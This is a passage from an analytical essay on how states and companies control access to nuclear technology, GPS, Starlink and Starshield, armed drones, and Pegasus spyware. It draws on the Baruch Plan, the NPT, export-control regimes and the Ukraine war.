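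American motives were more mixed. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch preferred no deal to one that ended the United States' lead, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and describes the Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt", but a committee of Congress is not a neutral source on American policy.

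A leader who sees no safe way to go first has every reason to negotiate for show, so insincerity is hard to separate from disagreement over which steps should come first. Still, Stalin's commitment to his own bomb suggests that a better timetable would not have won him over. This conclusion is tentative because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength in both atomic and conventional arms among the changes that might have made a deal possible. Two equal powers could each have given up the same thing at the same time, which was impossible when only one of them had bombs.

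### The treaty that came instead

States later settled for something much weaker than international ownership. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check the declarations, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

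The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on national plants and international inspectors, which is close to the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. They feared that atomic weapons would become widespread. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and in January 2025 they held 12,241 warheads, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Inspection has plainly worked better than the consultants expected, but it is not the only reason more states don't have the bomb. Bomb material is hard to make, and some states rely on an ally's weapons instead. The treaty does little about states outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

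India has long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty creates two unequal classes of state. Five countries keep weapons that the treaty forbids to everyone else, only because they tested them early, and they have no deadline for giving them up. Defenders of the treaty reply that the other members joined by choice and are safer because their neighbours made the same promise. Letting every state have the bomb would treat them equally, but more states would have it. Defenders add that the inequality is supposed to end with disarmament, but this argument has become less convincing. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A state can be safer under an unequal rule and still fairly complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

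The treaty's members meet periodically to review it. The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and ended on 22 May without agreement. It was the third conference in a row to fail, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Members last adopted a final document in 2010.

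The chairman did not say who had blocked the text. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran alone, while Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes it to differences over disarmament. The drafts show that both issues caused trouble. Negotiators could not agree even after dropping a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START.

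The treaty remains in force without a final document, but the dispute over Iran raises a basic problem with its inspections. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and says its programme is civilian, so other states must judge its intentions, as the consultants feared. At the time of the conference, Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Whatever Iran's reasons, a state that expects more bombing has cause to fear what inspectors might reveal, and its enemies have no assurance until the inspectors get in.

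## GPS and Starlink: satellite services whose owner can cut users off

The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and SpaceX, a company that Elon Musk controls, runs the internet service Starlink. Both help to guide weapons, and both have millions of civilian users. The owner of a satellite network keeps the satellites and can weaken or switch off the signal or connection that users receive. This gives the owner more control than an inspector, who has to work out what a state is doing in plants that the state owns.

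### A military signal that anyone can receive

The US Defense Department began developing GPS in 1973. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signals take to arrive and, with four satellites in view, calculates where it is. A bomb with a receiver can steer itself to a set of coordinates through cloud or smoke.

GPS receivers don't transmit, so the satellites cannot detect them, and their owners need no account. The United States therefore cannot cut off an individual user. It can degrade the signal for everyone, jam it in one area, or encrypt part of it. Anyone can use the open signal, while the encrypted signal requires keys that the United States gives to its own forces and approved allies.

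In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan's administration then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. GPS's designers had planned a non-military signal well before then, although people often describe the promise as the moment when GPS opened to the world. Studies in the 1970s found that this signal was too accurate, locating users to within 20 or 30 metres when the government had expected about 100, according to *Understanding Selective Availability (SA)* (2008), a blog post on the history of GPS.

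The government responded by adding a small deliberate error, called Selective Availability, to the satellites' timing signals. Military receivers could remove the error, but civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres. Civilian accuracy was therefore good enough to navigate a ship at sea but not to hit a particular building.

The error soon caused problems for the US military. Coalition troops in the Gulf War did not have enough military receivers and used civilian ones, so the United States temporarily turned the error off. Civilian engineers also found a way to correct it. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error in the GPS signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, even though another part of the government had introduced the error.

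President Clinton ended Selective Availability on all GPS satellites at once in May 2000. The government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one receiver's horizontal error was only 2.8 metres in the first few hours. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, this made Clinton's decision permanent.

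The United States could do this because it had learned to deny GPS locally. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, it announced that it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilians elsewhere (*Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*). This means jamming the open signal over the battlefield while American forces use the encrypted one. The government expects the two signals to become equally accurate eventually, but *GPS Accuracy* notes that the military signal will remain more secure and harder to jam.

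The Missile Technology Control Regime, one of the supplier regimes, also lists airborne satellite-navigation receivers that work above 600 metres per second (2,160 kilometres per hour) for export control, to keep cheap receivers out of ballistic missiles. Many civilian receivers stop working at high speeds or altitudes because of this rule or an older one. A state that can build its own receivers can ignore the limit. The limit also doesn't affect attack drones, most of which fly at a small fraction of that speed.

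### Why others built their own systems

Armies that relied on GPS had to trust the United States not to jam it. The Soviet Union avoided that risk by building its own system, GLONASS, and launched the first satellite in 1982. China launched its first BeiDou satellite in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020. The European Union approved its system, Galileo, in 2002 and began offering services in 2016. Spirent's *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post by a maker of test equipment, suggests that the deliberate error may have prompted Europe to build Galileo. It can't have been the only reason, because Europe approved Galileo after the error had ended. European governments also wanted a system under civilian control and a share of the industry.

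The United States objected to Europe's plan to put an encrypted Galileo signal for governments on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, because in a war it could not have jammed Galileo without jamming itself. Under an agreement of June 2004, the EU changed its signals to avoid the American military one, and the two sides adopted a common design for civilian signals so that one receiver could easily use both systems. The United States had to accept a second system it did not own, but it kept the ability to jam that system over a battlefield.

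It is doubtful that the United States denied India GPS during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, though this is often given as India's reason for building its own regional system, NavIC. The claim rests largely on Indian press accounts from years later, which don't include the request or the American reply. India also did not need permission to receive the open signal. Selective Availability was still on, but it degraded civilian accuracy all over the world, not just in Kashmir. The United States may have refused India access to the encrypted signal or jammed the open one locally, but neither is established. Even without a refusal, India would have had reason to want its own system, since a 100-metre error is a serious handicap when shelling a mountain ridge.

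### How Musk came to decide where Ukraine could strike

Starlink gives its owner much finer control than GPS does. Its terminals send as well as receive, each has its own identity, and the network needs a terminal's location to serve it. SpaceX can therefore cut off one terminal, every terminal in an area, or every terminal moving above a certain speed.

SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops used it for ordinary communications and then put terminals on weapons. An analyst explains in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, that the antenna on a sea drone lets the operator steer and see video of possible targets. Those two functions cover most of the steps from finding a target to hitting it in the attack sequence described earlier.

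Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, and that this stopped a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet in September 2022. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. The best-supported account is therefore that Musk refused to extend the service, and did not withdraw it during the attack.

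The second incident, near Kherson in southern Ukraine, was more serious if the reports are right. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the command, that Musk had told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake (carried in Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). According to Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, titled *Reuters*, engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones and artillery and upset a plan to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in the Daily Asian Age (2025).

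SpaceX has called the Kherson report inaccurate, according to a summary by Particle.news. The report relies on several anonymous sources. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November, though the shutdown may have let more Russian troops escape. The public did not hear of the order for almost three years.

The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine. It then began buying Starshield, a version for governments and armed forces that uses the Starlink satellites. Ukraine had access to 500 Starshield terminals under a pilot programme in 2024, and by the end of that year two Pentagon contracts covered 3,000, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Starshield access is still crippled* (2026). Germany reportedly pays for the current contract, which runs to April 2027.

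The Starshield contracts were supposed to put the US government in charge. Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026) concludes from the way the Space Force buys Starshield that the executive branch alone controls the on/off switch. That describes who may give the order, but SpaceX still operates the network, and a contract cannot show whether its engineers would wait for an order before making changes.

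Ukraine does not decide where Starlink works, and the service remains unavailable to its forces over Russia. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying that his defence ministry asked for American approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use it there.

### Shutting out Russia in 2026

US sanctions forbid selling Starlink to Russia, but Russian troops got terminals through third countries and used accounts in other people's names. By late 2025, they were mounting the terminals on attack drones. The satellite link made the drones hard to jam and let operators steer them in real time. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

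Ukraine and SpaceX first responded with a speed limit. Terminals on drones move much faster than those in trenches or hospitals, so the network can pick out likely weapons without knowing who owns them. By 31 January, it was cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour. Ukraine then introduced a whitelist of approved terminals. Soldiers register theirs through a military computer system, and civilians use post offices or public service centres. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks every terminal in the country that is not on it.

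The cut-off quickly affected Russian troops. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026), in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been 'cut off'*, quote a pro-Kremlin blogger who admitted that there were no alternatives at that moment. Another said that Russian radios still worked. The Insider reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, but the timing alone does not prove that the cut-off was the reason. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connections. One officer said that two of her combat positions went silent until her unit brought in another system.

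The whitelist also depended on Ukraine knowing whom it was registering. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that investigators later found a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Khimich argues that a service sold to the general public cannot reliably keep out military abuse, so governments must either restrict civilian sales or accept some risk. The February cut-off suggests that the choice is less stark, because an imperfect whitelist still did Russia a lot of harm and required some paperwork from civilians.

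### The Starshield slowdown

Ukraine then faced the same kind of limit, although its military accounts had been exempt from the February speed limit. On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on moving drones began losing their connections without warning. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that at least three units lost contact at 75 kilometres per hour, roughly what one would expect if the exemption had stopped working. A day later the threshold was about 160 kilometres per hour, still too low for many of the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones, including Russia's new jet-powered models.

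Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries and had threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons. The drones that reach the refineries do not use Starlink, so the slowdown could not have stopped those raids, but it could have served as punishment or a warning. A Ukrainian specialist who spoke to Militarnyi did not rule out a software fault.

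Nobody publicly accepted responsibility for limiting Ukraine's access, and sources gave reporters contradictory answers about who had made the decision. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the Pentagon had received the instruction from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Other sources blamed Musk, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.

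| Speaker | Who decided, on the speaker's account |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | The US military and ultimately the president, because the government owns and controls Starshield |
| Pete Hegseth, US defence secretary | Not the administration; SpaceX can enforce its terms of service |
| Marco Rubio, US secretary of state | SpaceX, under a private commercial contract |
| Donald Trump, US president | He did not know, but wanted to find out |

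UA.News' *US senators call for investigation into Starshield restrictions for Ukraine* reports that Musk also said Ukraine had broken the terms of use by using Starlink in offensive operations. If so, a supplier was enforcing its own limits on how an army may fight, an issue that also arises in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government makes such decisions.

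By 24 October, Starshield was working at over 400 kilometres per hour, according to Báo Mới's *Đảng Dân chủ Mỹ gửi 'tối hậu thư'* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. On 12 November, Zelensky said the 160-kilometre limit was back along the front and over occupied territory. SpaceX said it had changed nothing, and Musk accused Zelensky of making false claims. Zelensky later said service had returned after he spoke to Rubio, but that he didn't know who had fixed it, according to Fakti.bg's *Zelensky*.

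### Satellite images

Losing satellite images affects an army less immediately than losing its data link, but it makes targets harder to find and damage harder to assess. American companies sell many of the best commercial images, and the US government has several ways to limit who sees them.

A 1992 law requires American firms to have a federal licence to operate imaging satellites. The government can order a licensed firm to stop taking or selling pictures of an area for reasons of national security or foreign policy, a power known as "shutter control". It can also buy the pictures. During the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, it paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to one commercial satellite's images of the area. This avoided a court fight over whether shutter control violates press freedom.

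Since 1997, a separate law has barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those buyers can easily get from foreign companies. For years the government set the limit at two metres of ground per pixel. In 2020 it lowered the figure to 40 centimetres because foreign companies' images had improved.

In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Trump and Zelensky, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government programme that distributes commercial images, as Maxar, the main supplier, confirmed. This third way of cutting off access did not require shutter control, because the government had bought the images and could stop sharing them. It restored access after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal on 11 March.

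### Who answers for a cut-off

State ownership made the major decisions about GPS fairly easy to trace. A president announced the end of Selective Availability, the government published its reasons, and the change applied to everyone. But the technology may explain this as much as state ownership does. Nobody can quietly degrade a GPS satellite's open signal for one battalion, because every receiver in view would show the error. The suspension of Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025 was also a government decision, and a foreign army had no more right to appeal it than to appeal a decision by Musk.

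Starshield's mix of public and private control made it harder to tell who was responsible, because the White House could point to SpaceX's terms of service and SpaceX could point to the government's ownership. If the service had been purely private, only SpaceX could have been responsible. A fairly simple remedy could be a contract that lets SpaceX change the service in a war zone only on a written order from a named official, with a copy to Congress. The contract would need an exception for emergencies such as a captured terminal.

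Congress has some power over both SpaceX and the executive branch. EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026) reports that senators asked SpaceX to preserve its records and say by 30 November who had authorised any limits. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, warned that the committee could not authorise money for systems the government would not fully control. The Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026) describes his letters to Musk and to the director of national intelligence. Carrying out the threat would be awkward because the Pentagon depends on SpaceX for much of what would lose funding. Ukraine has no votes in Congress or shares in SpaceX to give it a say. The European governments that pay for many of its terminals have more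 influence, and have warned SpaceX that it could lose future contracts over limits.

Users can also protect themselves by finding a substitute. For satellite images this can take days, since other countries' companies and armed forces have satellites too. During the week of the 2025 suspension, France said it was giving Ukraine intelligence. Substitutes for GPS took far longer to build. Galileo took 14 years from approval to its first services, and BeiDou took 20 years from its first satellite to global coverage. But an ordinary phone can now use all four global systems, so switching off GPS alone would no longer leave most users without navigation.

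Substitutes for Starlink are harder to find. Ukrainian drone crews had other links for some missions, and one battalion told Militarnyi that everyone had expected to lose Starlink at some point. The Insider reported that Russian troops faced going back to cables and field telephones. Those are not much use for steering a fast drone far behind the front. The EU plans its own satellite internet network, IRIS², but does not expect it to be fully working until around 2030.

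## Armed drones: a group of suppliers that agreed not to sell

A state that sells a drone outright keeps far less control over it than SpaceX keeps over Starlink. After the sale, the seller can do little more than stop sending spare parts and ammunition, so most of its influence comes beforehand, when it can still refuse to sell. For large drones, the main attempt to coordinate such refusals is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six allies set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

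### A rule written for missiles

The regime is not a treaty. It now has 35 members, including Russia and Turkey. Members apply common guidelines through their own laws and regularly tell each other which sales they have refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In 1994 they also agreed not to undercut each other by making a sale another member had refused. But the regime has no inspectors or penalties, and the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

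The regime's strictest rules cover Category I items, which include missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram threshold was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members accept a "strong presumption to deny" these sales, whatever the buyer wants the item for. They may make an exception on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives a binding promise not to alter, copy or resell the item without permission. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. No member may export a factory for making Category I items.

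Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load, as well as many dual-use parts. Members decide on these sales case by case, but should normally refuse if they judge that the buyer wants the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Drones that fall short of both categories are outside the regime, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). Some drones with large spray tanks are an exception, because an attacker could use them to spread chemical or biological agents.

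The regime exempts aircraft with a pilot on board. Drones came under the missile rules because in 1987 most were practice targets on one-way flights or very short-range surveillance craft. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann give this history in a 2020 article, available as Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. The United States later built drones such as the Reaper, which circles for many hours, fires missiles and flies home. A Reaper is more like a slow fighter aircraft than a cruise missile, but the rules still treated it as a missile.

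| Aircraft | Approximate load | Approximate range | Under the regime's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter (US) | 7,700 kg | Over 3,000 km | Exempt, because it has a pilot |
| MQ-9 Reaper (US) | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | Category I |
| TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | Over 300 km | Category II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg | Over 1,000 km | Would be Category II, but Iran is not a member |
| Small racing-type drone with explosives | A few kg | Usually under 30 km | Not covered |

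Under the guidelines, members could therefore sell an ally an F-16 but were supposed to refuse to sell it a Reaper, even though the F-16 carries more than four times as much.

### China, Turkey and Iran as sellers

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019, according to the article in Al Majalla, and 11 of the 18 bought from China. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

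China is not a member of the regime. It promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines and asked to join in 2004, but members doubted its export controls and did not admit it. China claims that the drones it exports fall just below Category I, but the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name it as a Category I exporter. If China is right, building slightly smaller drones allowed it to become a major supplier without breaking its promise.

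China also attached fewer conditions to its sales. Under a 2015 US policy, buyers of American drones had to promise to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. A buyer that broke the rules could lose its supply of parts and ammunition. By refusing most sales, the United States also gave up this control over how drones were used, because countries that bought Chinese drones had made no such promises to Washington.

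Turkey, a member since 1997, shows a different weakness in the regime. Its TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so Turkey could sell it widely without facing the strong presumption of refusal. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to a total of 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of the sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

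These sales can bring the seller a good deal of influence. In late 2019, the government in Tripoli was losing Libya's civil war to forces supported by Chinese-made drones from the United Arab Emirates. Turkey sent the government TB2s, pilots, training and jamming equipment in return for concessions on offshore oil and gas. The government drove back the attack on its capital and became heavily dependent on Turkey.

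Iran does not belong to the group or follow its guidelines. Its main drone export is the Shahed-136, which flies to a set of coordinates and explodes. Between 2022 and 2025 Iran exported 6,800 drones, 99 percent of them to Russia, according to Shafaq News' *US and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports*. The figures come from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms sales, and include Shaheds that Russia built under an Iranian licence.

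SIPRI's count of about 2,000 Iranian drones a year is probably much too low, at least for Russian production. Ukraine's air force counted more than 6,000 long-range attack drones and decoys in July 2025 alone. Once Russia had its own production line, it no longer had to ask Iran for each shipment. The regime might not have prevented this even if Iran had been a member, because its ban on exporting factories applies only to Category I, and a Shahed carries about a tenth of the load needed to fall into that category.

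### Which countries obtained armed drones

China's entry into the market also changed which kinds of government got armed drones. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) built a dataset of the countries that pursued or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and tested whether security threats, the form of government and a desire for status helped explain which countries did so.

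From 1994 to 2010, whether a country was a democracy had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. The earlier article reports that they were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire one. Horowitz and his co-authors attribute the change to China, which made armed drones much easier for non-democracies to buy without doing the same for democracies. Of the 11 countries that bought from China, nine were non-democracies in the year they first got the drones. States that faced security threats such as terrorism were more likely to pursue armed drones, and so were states that sought status.

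The result for the earlier period is weaker than it sounds because only three countries had armed drones before 2011, and with so few cases a statistical test can easily miss a real difference. The explanation for the later period is more convincing because the sales records show where the drones came from. But if China had refused to sell, some of its customers might have found another seller or built their own. The data also end before many of Turkey's sales. Turkey sold drones to 28 countries between 2022 and 2025, and its customers include democracies such as Poland and Romania, so the gap between democracies and non-democracies may have narrowed since.

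### The United States reinterprets the rule

The United States first tried to change the regime from within. It presented a paper in 2017 and proposed in 2018 that members treat some slower drones as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* explains that changing the regime's list requires consensus. The other members did not agree to the proposal.

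On 24 July 2020, President Trump's administration announced that it would apply the change on its own, treating selected Category I drones that could not exceed 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. These drones included the Reaper, and the speed limit excluded many cruise missiles. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), by the State Department official responsible, described the policy as "responsibly implementing" the presumption of denial, but the policy removed that presumption for the selected drones.

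President Biden's administration kept the policy. On 15 September 2025, after Trump returned to office, the State Department went further and said it would review requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The State Department still considers each sale separately, and buyers may still have to accept conditions on use.

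CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after the first reinterpretation in July 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that fear of advanced technology falling into enemy hands discouraged the United States from giving Ukraine large drones. The regime may therefore deserve less blame for lost American sales than its critics give it.

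Critics of the regime still want larger changes. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 policy "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried in 2018 that if members relaxed the rule for drones because armies use them in ordinary wars, they could later relax it for ballistic and cruise missiles for the same reason. The United States added to this risk by making the change through a reinterpretation of the guidelines, because Russia is also a member and could reinterpret them for missiles it wants to sell.

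### Drones too small for the threshold

Both armies in the war in Ukraine rely heavily on drones that no version of the 500-kilogram rule would cover. Many are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. A workshop can build one from motors, batteries, cameras and radio parts made for hobbyists, then add a few kilograms of explosives. Some newer models can complete the attack without a pilot, which brings them into the debate over autonomous weapons.

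Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. President Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate, but even if both sides inflated their 2024 figures tenfold, they obtained about 300,000 drones that year. SIPRI counted 16,822 military drone exports worldwide from 2022 to 2025, leaving out most small drones.

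A threshold for each aircraft also does not account for how many the buyer can afford. Ten Shaheds with 50-kilogram warheads carry as much as one drone at the Category I limit, and can hit ten places. This matters a great deal for conventional attacks on power stations and apartment blocks, but less for the regime's original purpose of limiting nuclear delivery, because nobody can divide a nuclear warhead among ten drones.

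Small drones also suit groups that have no airfields. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, while the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. The second figure includes groups that may have attacked only once, so it is a better measure of how widely drone attacks have spread than of how much damage they do. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer, deadlier and easier to start.

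Some groups get their drones from a state. Iran has supplied attack drones to Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. But the Modern War Institute's *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption* summarises a study of 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, which found that a group's ties to other groups predicted drone use better than Iranian sponsorship did. One plausible reason is that groups teach each other how to build and fly drones, which export licences for aircraft can do little to prevent.

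Governments could license the parts instead, but farmers, photographers and surveyors buy the same parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, another supplier regime, lists some smaller drones and components. The United States has recently been loosening its controls on civilian drones. Under a rule that took effect on 13 August 2026, companies can export most civilian drones to most countries without a licence if the drones fly for less than three hours and less than 300 kilometres, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. The previous limit on flight time was 30 minutes. The Commerce Department kept tighter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment to stop adversaries from buying cheap drones for the expensive sensors in them.

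China has more power over small drones because its companies dominate the civilian market and make many of the parts. On 19 October 2026, it announced new export rules that take effect on 18 November. Exporters need a licence for certain autopilots and engines, some complete drones and the technology for making them, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that the rules tighten controls on riskier items and ease them for products widely used by civilians.

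If China enforced such rules strictly, it could probably do more to limit small drones than all 35 members of the missile regime. But both Russia and Ukraine have depended on Chinese parts throughout the war, so China's decisions about whom to supply would affect who wins, and other countries would have no say in them.

### Did the regime fail?

The regime did badly at keeping armed drones from spreading. The number of countries that had obtained them rose from three to 21 in nine years. American restraint changed which drones many countries bought and left the United States with less say over how those countries used them. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* concludes that existing arrangements cover only parts of the problem and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

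The regime has a better record on missiles, which were its founders' main concern. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint ballistic missile project, and Brazil and South Africa gave up missile or space-rocket programmes. Money troubles and diplomatic pressure contributed, but restricting the supply of parts also made such programmes slower and more expensive.

The largest drones have also stayed fairly rare. The Congressional Research Service names Britain, France, Germany and Italy as recipients of Category I drones from the United States. Japan and South Korea have since received some too, and all six belong to the regime. SIPRI counted only 486 exports of large reusable drones worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Turkey supplied 281 of them, and its best-known model, the TB2, is well below the Category I limit. If China did keep its exports just under that limit, the rule influenced even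 a country outside the regime.

Large drones might have remained rare without any agreement. They are expensive, need trained crews and long-distance data links, and are easier to shoot down than fighter aircraft. Iran, Syria and the Houthis have shot down American ones. The Saudi request is some evidence that refusals to sell left demand unmet, since 100 Reapers would equal about a fifth of the world's exports of large reusable drones over four years. If the United States approves the sale and other countries follow with similar orders, the case that the regime delayed the spread of the most capable drones will look much stronger.

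The delay is worth less than it would have been in 2010. A Reaper can watch a road for a day and strike with little warning, so it still gives its owner a large advantage over an enemy without air defences. Against an enemy that can shoot it down, an army may get more from thousands of cheap drones, most of which the regime does not restrict.

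## Pegasus: spyware sold to governments under state licence

Israel's government had far more say over the supply of phone spyware than the missile regime's members had over armed drones, which they could not stop outsiders from selling. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Feldstein and Kot (2023) identified 74 governments that had bought commercial tools for breaking into phones. Of these, 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Israeli firms need their defence ministry's permission to sell such tools abroad. The best known of these firms is NSO Group, which makes Pegasus.

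### What the buyer gets

Whoever operates Pegasus can read a phone's messages and files, listen to its calls, track its location and turn on its microphone and camera. Pegasus runs on the phone itself, so it can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. End-to-end encryption, which stops anyone between two phones from reading a message, therefore gives no protection against it. A large part of the demand for spyware exists because encryption has made ordinary wiretaps much less useful.

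Some attacks require the target to click a link. In a "zero-click" attack, data sent through an ordinary app exploits a flaw in the phone's software, and the owner doesn't have to do anything. Developers keep fixing such flaws, so NSO has to keep finding or buying new ones (AI models that find software flaws could make this cheaper). Its customers pay for updates, training and support as well as the program. WhatsApp claimed in a court filing made public in 2024 that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

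NSO can stop serving a customer, so it has more control after a sale than a drone maker does. According to Arab News, its spokesperson claimed in 2021 that it had ended several contracts with agencies that misused its products. But the customer chooses the targets, and NSO has long maintained that it doesn't see who they are unless it investigates a complaint.

### A licence that served foreign policy

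NSO sells only to governments. A 2007 law also requires it to get export licences from the Israeli defence ministry, so Israeli officials decide which governments may buy Pegasus, and those governments decide whom to hack.

Israeli officials consider Israel's own interests when they grant or refuse a licence. Feldstein and Kot report that by March 2022 Israel had blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets. Officials reportedly feared a confrontation with Russia, whose forces in Syria were letting Israel act against Iran and Hezbollah there. Ukraine and Estonia were not the buyers most likely to hack dissidents, and governments with far worse records got licences.

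Israel could also grant a licence as a favour. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved towards Israel's position in United Nations votes after they obtained Pegasus, and that sales helped Israel win over Arab governments. Countries change their votes for many reasons, so the timing doesn't prove a bargain, but Israel probably considered the diplomatic value of licences it could refuse.

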